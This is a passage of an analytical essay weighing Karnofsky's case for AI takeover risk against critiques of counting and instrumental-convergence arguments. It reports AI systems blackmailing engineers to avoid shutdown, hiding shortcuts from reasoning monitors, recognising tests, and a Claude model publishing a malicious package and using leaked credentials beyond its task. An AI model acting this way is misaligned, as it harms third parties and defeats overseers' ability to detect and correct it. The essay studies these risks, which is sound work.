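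Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) supports part of the objection. Turner argued that a reward does not automatically become what a system aims for. It strengthens whatever computations came before it, and these may be aimed at something else or at nothing in particular. This makes "digital representations of human approval" a less obvious candidate for an AI's aim, and it means that a system that never tries a deceptive answer gets no reward for one. However, a system can still give persuasive wrong answers without planning to, and reward will then strengthen whatever produced them. Even if Turner is right, the resulting aim may not be the one developers wanted.

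### Counting the possible aims

Some writers argue by counting that because many aims are possible, a bad one is likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the usual form: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Carlsmith applied this to "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers for training to produce.

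Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), published on their AI Optimists blog. They showed that, by the same reasoning, neural networks could not learn arithmetic. Suppose a network is trained on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers. The number of possible rules that fit all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these rules give nonsense on new problems. Yet networks trained on such examples do learn to add numbers that were not in their training examples.

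Ordinary training finds networks that generalize well even though bad ones are available. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately searched for networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on others. They found such networks close to the one that ordinary training produced, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training is therefore clearly not a random choice among all the networks that fit the training examples.

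They also argue against the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" which training fills separately from the rest of the system. They think goals are just a way of describing patterns of behaviour. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With more plans to choose from, the first program would probably, rather than start blackmailing the administrators, find plans that exploit quirks of the rating program, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. That would be bad, but different from the patient pursuit of power that Karnofsky fears.

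Several people replied that a sensible count gives more weight to simpler rules. More settings of a network correspond to a simple rule than to a complicated one, so a weighted count predicts that networks will learn to add. One commenter argued that a weighted count still predicts trouble with goals, because a system able to scheme can give the right answers in training whatever its goal is. The commenter accepted that scheming takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but thought this might be only very weak evidence against scheming.

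Another participant pointed to an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in just a few percent of the training games, the problem went away. The result partly supports Karnofsky, because training produced an unintended aim that looked exactly like the intended one. But it also shows that a little well-chosen data can be enough to correct such an aim, even though countless stranger rules would have fitted the same data.

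Belrose and Pope refute the simple counting argument for scheming, but they go too far in concluding that scheming has perhaps a 0.1% chance or less of emerging by itself. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely, and they only briefly discuss their positive evidence about what networks tend to learn.

Their evidence also does not weaken Karnofsky's argument about fallible judges, which does not involve counting. In the coin game, the researchers knew where the coin was and could reward the AI correctly. But if a judge systematically marks true answers as wrong, a network that is good at learning the real patterns in its training data may learn the judge's mistakes too.

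### What training has changed in practice

An earlier Anthropic study found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened largely because training had failed to cover such situations, rather than because it had accidentally encouraged the behavior. Safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with little practice in using tools. The model seemed to treat an unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and to do what AIs do in such stories. It behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

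This complicates the idea that human text is a safe place to start, since it includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. But further training changed that starting point fairly easily. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate tests on a smaller model, the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

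They also compared ways of teaching good behaviour to Claude Sonnet 4, using scenarios that tempted it to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data by training the model to advise *users* facing ethical dilemmas. That model also did better on a broader audit, which suggests it had learned something more general than how to pass the test.

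The researchers tried choosing training examples with the model Anthropic used to imitate human preferences, but this worked even worse than the basic method. They believe this automated judge was itself poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, known as reward hacking, if its training encourages this. Their results are therefore reassuring about a model's starting point, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when training keeps rewarding the wrong answers. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers on the project, had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

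Good training does not always carry over either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow settings. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce OpenAI's finding that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness improved its behaviour much more broadly. They got the same effect with one of OpenAI's open models but much weaker effects with others. They suspected that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

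Researchers have had more success with failures they can measure objectively. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not used. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could show whether a fix had worked. They contrast these failures with tasks where flawed human judgment might miss errors, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report.

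## From unintended aims to seeking power, and whether we would notice

In Karnofsky's argument, an unintended aim leads to disaster only if power over people would help achieve it. He thinks such power usually would help. That view is a form of instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means serve very different aims.

### Controlling the world and fetching the coffee

*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that controlling the whole world would probably help with any aim at all. It also quotes Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An AI system will probably not reach its aim if people switch it off or heavily modify it, and they can do this for as long as they are in charge. Karnofsky grants that defeating all of humanity might seem a disproportionate way to stay switched on.

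Karnofsky knows many people who are trying to make a lot of money, and none of them is trying to take over the world first. He says this is because no human could do it in a world full of other humans, and at least some would refuse because it would feel wrong. He expects neither obstacle to stop advanced AI. He argued in an earlier essay that AI systems no more capable than a very capable person could defeat humanity together, because they could copy themselves until they outnumbered people or had more resources. He also thinks training AI to see taking power as wrong would be as hard as training it to be honest, since developers can punish only the power grabs that they notice and can stop. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that seeking power often leads to results that developers reward, so punishing it when they see it could end up rewarding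 more discreet ways of doing it.

Karnofsky admits that the saying about control is not literally true. For example, an AI might aim to sit in a chair for five minutes, or to win the world chess championship "fair and square", which rules out crushing opponents with vastly greater resources. He doubts that trial-and-error training for ambitious work would produce such aims, but adds that he has not defended this point as tightly as he could.

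### Why modest aims might not last

A note to the essay gives one reason for the doubt. Imagine a system whose unintended aim is to double its computing power. It works well so that it stays in use until it gets the chance. Eventually it succeeds, perhaps by hacking or by persuading someone to help. It then has no more reason to work well, so its developers modify or replace it. If this happens many times, the systems that stay in use will be those whose aims are harder to satisfy. At some point, those aims will be so hard to satisfy that controlling the world would help.

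Karnofsky calls this a stylised story about one possible dynamic, and it has gaps. An aim can stay modest even if it is never completed, as when an assistant has to buy a new television every day. Developers might also notice that their systems kept pursuing things nobody had asked for, and look for ways to build systems that didn't. The story therefore fits poorly with his claim that the risk would give few clear warnings.

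Karnofsky finds this part of the essay reasonably convincing, but less so than the rest, and he thinks more detailed discussions also "tend to be short of conclusive". He does not use theorems about utility maximisers to strengthen the argument.

### What random aims would favour

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things, but getting it would take too much time and the attempt might fail. If a machine's only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

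Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its aims were random. The agent's utility function D gives each possible outcome W a random number, with no outcome favoured in advance. The agent values an action A by averaging over the outcomes that might follow:

value of A = Σ D(W) × P(W if A)

The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Given any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. If its only options are to gather resources or not, its random aims make neither choice more likely.

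With more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. If the numbers D(W) come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the value of an action has a standard deviation of σ × √(Σ P(W if A)²). This is σ for an action certain to lead to one outcome and σ/2 for an action with an equal chance of each of four outcomes. Because the predictable action's value varies more, that action is more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

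In many decisions the agent is also more likely to keep its aims than to change them, and more likely to choose actions that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days. It takes the first only if it likes that one best, so it waits four times out of five.

Having more choices later is not the same as having power or staying alive. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can play Russian roulette or stay safe. Staying safe ends the game, while surviving a round brings the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random aims will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. Similarly, wiping out humanity might remove a threat to the agent but also leave it with fewer decisions to make. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that an agent is more likely to choose power-seeking plans because there are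 more of them, but less likely to because they leave more to chance, and had no idea which effect would be stronger.

Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains grains of truth but is "mostly false". In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute a point Gallow accepts, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

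These results count against inferring that a system will seek power merely because it has an aim. Karnofsky, however, does not assume random aims. He assumes that developers push their systems toward open-ended results, such as outdoing every rival company, and more resources nearly always help with those. His argument therefore depends on whether training for ambitious work also makes the *unintended* aims ambitious. He supports this with the replacement story and what he calls a guess.

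### How much power, and at what cost

Even an agent that finds power useful may not do whatever it takes to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) writes that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to him. For a catastrophe, an AI would have to give people so little weight that it was willing to disempower all of them to gain power. Most unintended aims are nowhere near that bad. For example, an AI might slightly overvalue situations in which people drink green tea.

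Thorstad also doubts that training would go so badly wrong. In an informal test, Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model said no and gave sensible moral reasons, which shows that it understood what people would object to. But a dangerous system of the kind Karnofsky describes would give the same answer, because it would know what its judges wanted to hear.

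Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alex Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power of a state s as

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from s onward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer.

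Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. In four of them the highest value is in the room, so most assignments favour staying on.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest-value state is in Dreamland five times out of six. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there, which would give developers an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

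Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responded to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. An agent with random aims is then at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less. But many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent must choose between two abilities:

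| Ability | Chance of avoiding one terrible outcome | Chance of getting one ideal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that would be content with anything except one terrible outcome should choose the ability to rule that outcome out, while an agent that would be content with only one outcome should choose the ability to make it more likely. Nobody can say which ability an agent will prefer without knowing its aim.

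Near-absolute power, by contrast, would let an agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which is at least about as good as any other position, whatever the agent's aim. Tarsney concludes that most agents with a good chance of getting such power would find it tempting, unless they could already expect very good results or would have to give up too much to try. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power and the attempt is risky, instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting what agents do. Tarsney's result is especially relevant to Karnofsky's argument, which is about systems that could actually win.

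It still does not establish how strong the temptation would be. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's criticism by not assuming that aims are random. It argues that people's ability to override an agent hinders the agent whatever its goal. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of this pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### Many AI systems at once

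Some people hope that AI systems with different aims would balance one another, so that none could defeat humanity. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but would be very nervous about counting on it. Systems from different companies might share dangerous aims because their developers used similar training methods. Systems with different aims might also join forces against people and then divide up the world. He suggests that AI systems might find it easier to verify and enforce agreements with one another than with people.

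In a 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to an AI takeover would involve coordination between AIs at different companies. But he thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

### Why the warnings might be unclear

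Karnofsky would worry much less if he expected developers to see dangerous aims in time to correct them. He compares the risk to a coup, which is hard to see coming because the plotters hide it.

Karnofsky sketches how this might happen. Early in training, developers catch a system deceiving them and punish it. It then behaves well, so they release it. After release, some systems embezzle money or try to talk people into doing strange things. When developers find out, they train against this behaviour or shut those systems down. Accidents become rarer, and many people conclude that AI is getting safer. But the punishment could have taught the systems either to be honest or to avoid deception that someone might notice, and both would look like improvement. Shutting down the systems that get caught also leaves those that are better at hiding in use. He expects plenty of warning signs along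 the way, including failed takeover attempts, but fears that companies racing one another would not act on them.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky added that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong, and to be as helpful and honest as possible while it waits for people to put it in charge of more and more.

Both good and bad behaviour fit this view, so good behaviour counts against it only in tests where a concealing system would often misbehave. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be honest or concealing, and that a concealing system would misbehave in 20% of tests because it cannot always tell them from real opportunities. A concealing system would then pass 20 independent tests only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), so if the system passes them all, the probability that it is concealing falls from 50% to about 1%. If a concealing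 system recognised tests so well that it misbehaved in only 0.1% of them, the probability would fall only to 49.5%.

Researchers can also look inside a system for signs of a hidden aim. Karnofsky thought in 2022 that such work might eventually reveal what a system was aiming for, but was less likely to show how to change it. To check their methods, researchers can train a model to have a hidden bad aim and see whether they find it. If researchers reliably found planted aims this way but kept finding none in ordinary models, that would be evidence against Karnofsky's view. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with deliberately adversarial training as one reason to think that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

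### Evidence from autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Google, Anthropic and the non-profit evaluator METR published findings that bear on different steps of Karnofsky's argument. None of them shows an AI system seeking power for an aim of its own.

The Google finding concerns Karnofsky's claim about warnings. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which on its own would have looked like better behaviour. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

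This supports the idea that punishing visible misconduct can teach a model to hide it. It does not show that the model planned to deceive anyone, since a model can learn to leave something out of its reasoning because mentioning it is penalised. Google also noticed the problem and gave it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a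 phone number to get the email address, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider, registered and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the model went after money, accounts and passwords that were useful for its task. It also makes Thorstad's test less reassuring, since a model that can explain why something is harmful may still do it to finish a task. But the testers had assigned the aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond it, no coordination between models and no attempt at concealment, although its assessment of one of the four incidents is preliminary.

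The incidents were also ambiguous, as Karnofsky expected warning signs to be. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on those statements. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed this incident, because it judged from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

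Two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of tests in a simulated version, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That may be real progress, but the newer models took those actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. So we can't infer much from this result about what they would do if they thought the environment was real.

Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as these four, which is mild evidence against widespread hidden misconduct. However, the search looked for signs of internet access, not for deception in general.

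In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

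If a system cannot take over, its failure to try is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Systems that cannot take over now may also become able to later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

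### Karnofsky's later odds

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and that October co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). He and his colleagues judged that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by the company's own models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

He is less sure about future systems. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025, he gave roughly a 50% chance of things going well even if people remain reckless. His 2022 figure assumed that developers took no specific countermeasures, so the new estimate is not a direct update of it. His job and his wife's position give him a large financial stake in Anthropic, which is acknowledged in the interview.

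Karnofsky is hopeful partly because he distinguishes AI systems that are merely misaligned from those that also seek power. He thinks the first systems with roughly human abilities might be somewhat misaligned without all of them seeking power, in which case fairly simple measures could get useful work out of them. Even a few months of this could equal millions of years of one person's work on alignment, risk assessment and safety technology before far more capable systems arrive. He also thinks partial success could be enough, because several responsible companies could use their AIs to detect and counter rogue ones.

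This outlook leaves more room for the possibility that the 2022 essay had the most trouble ruling out, that AIs will have unintended aims that do not lead them to seek power. But people would still need to know whether they could trust the safety research those systems produced. A clean record would not be enough to show this because, as Karnofsky himself points out, an AI might do nothing wrong while it waits for an opportunity. He thinks people are taking far more risk than they should, and he sees no way to make the risk really low without government policy.
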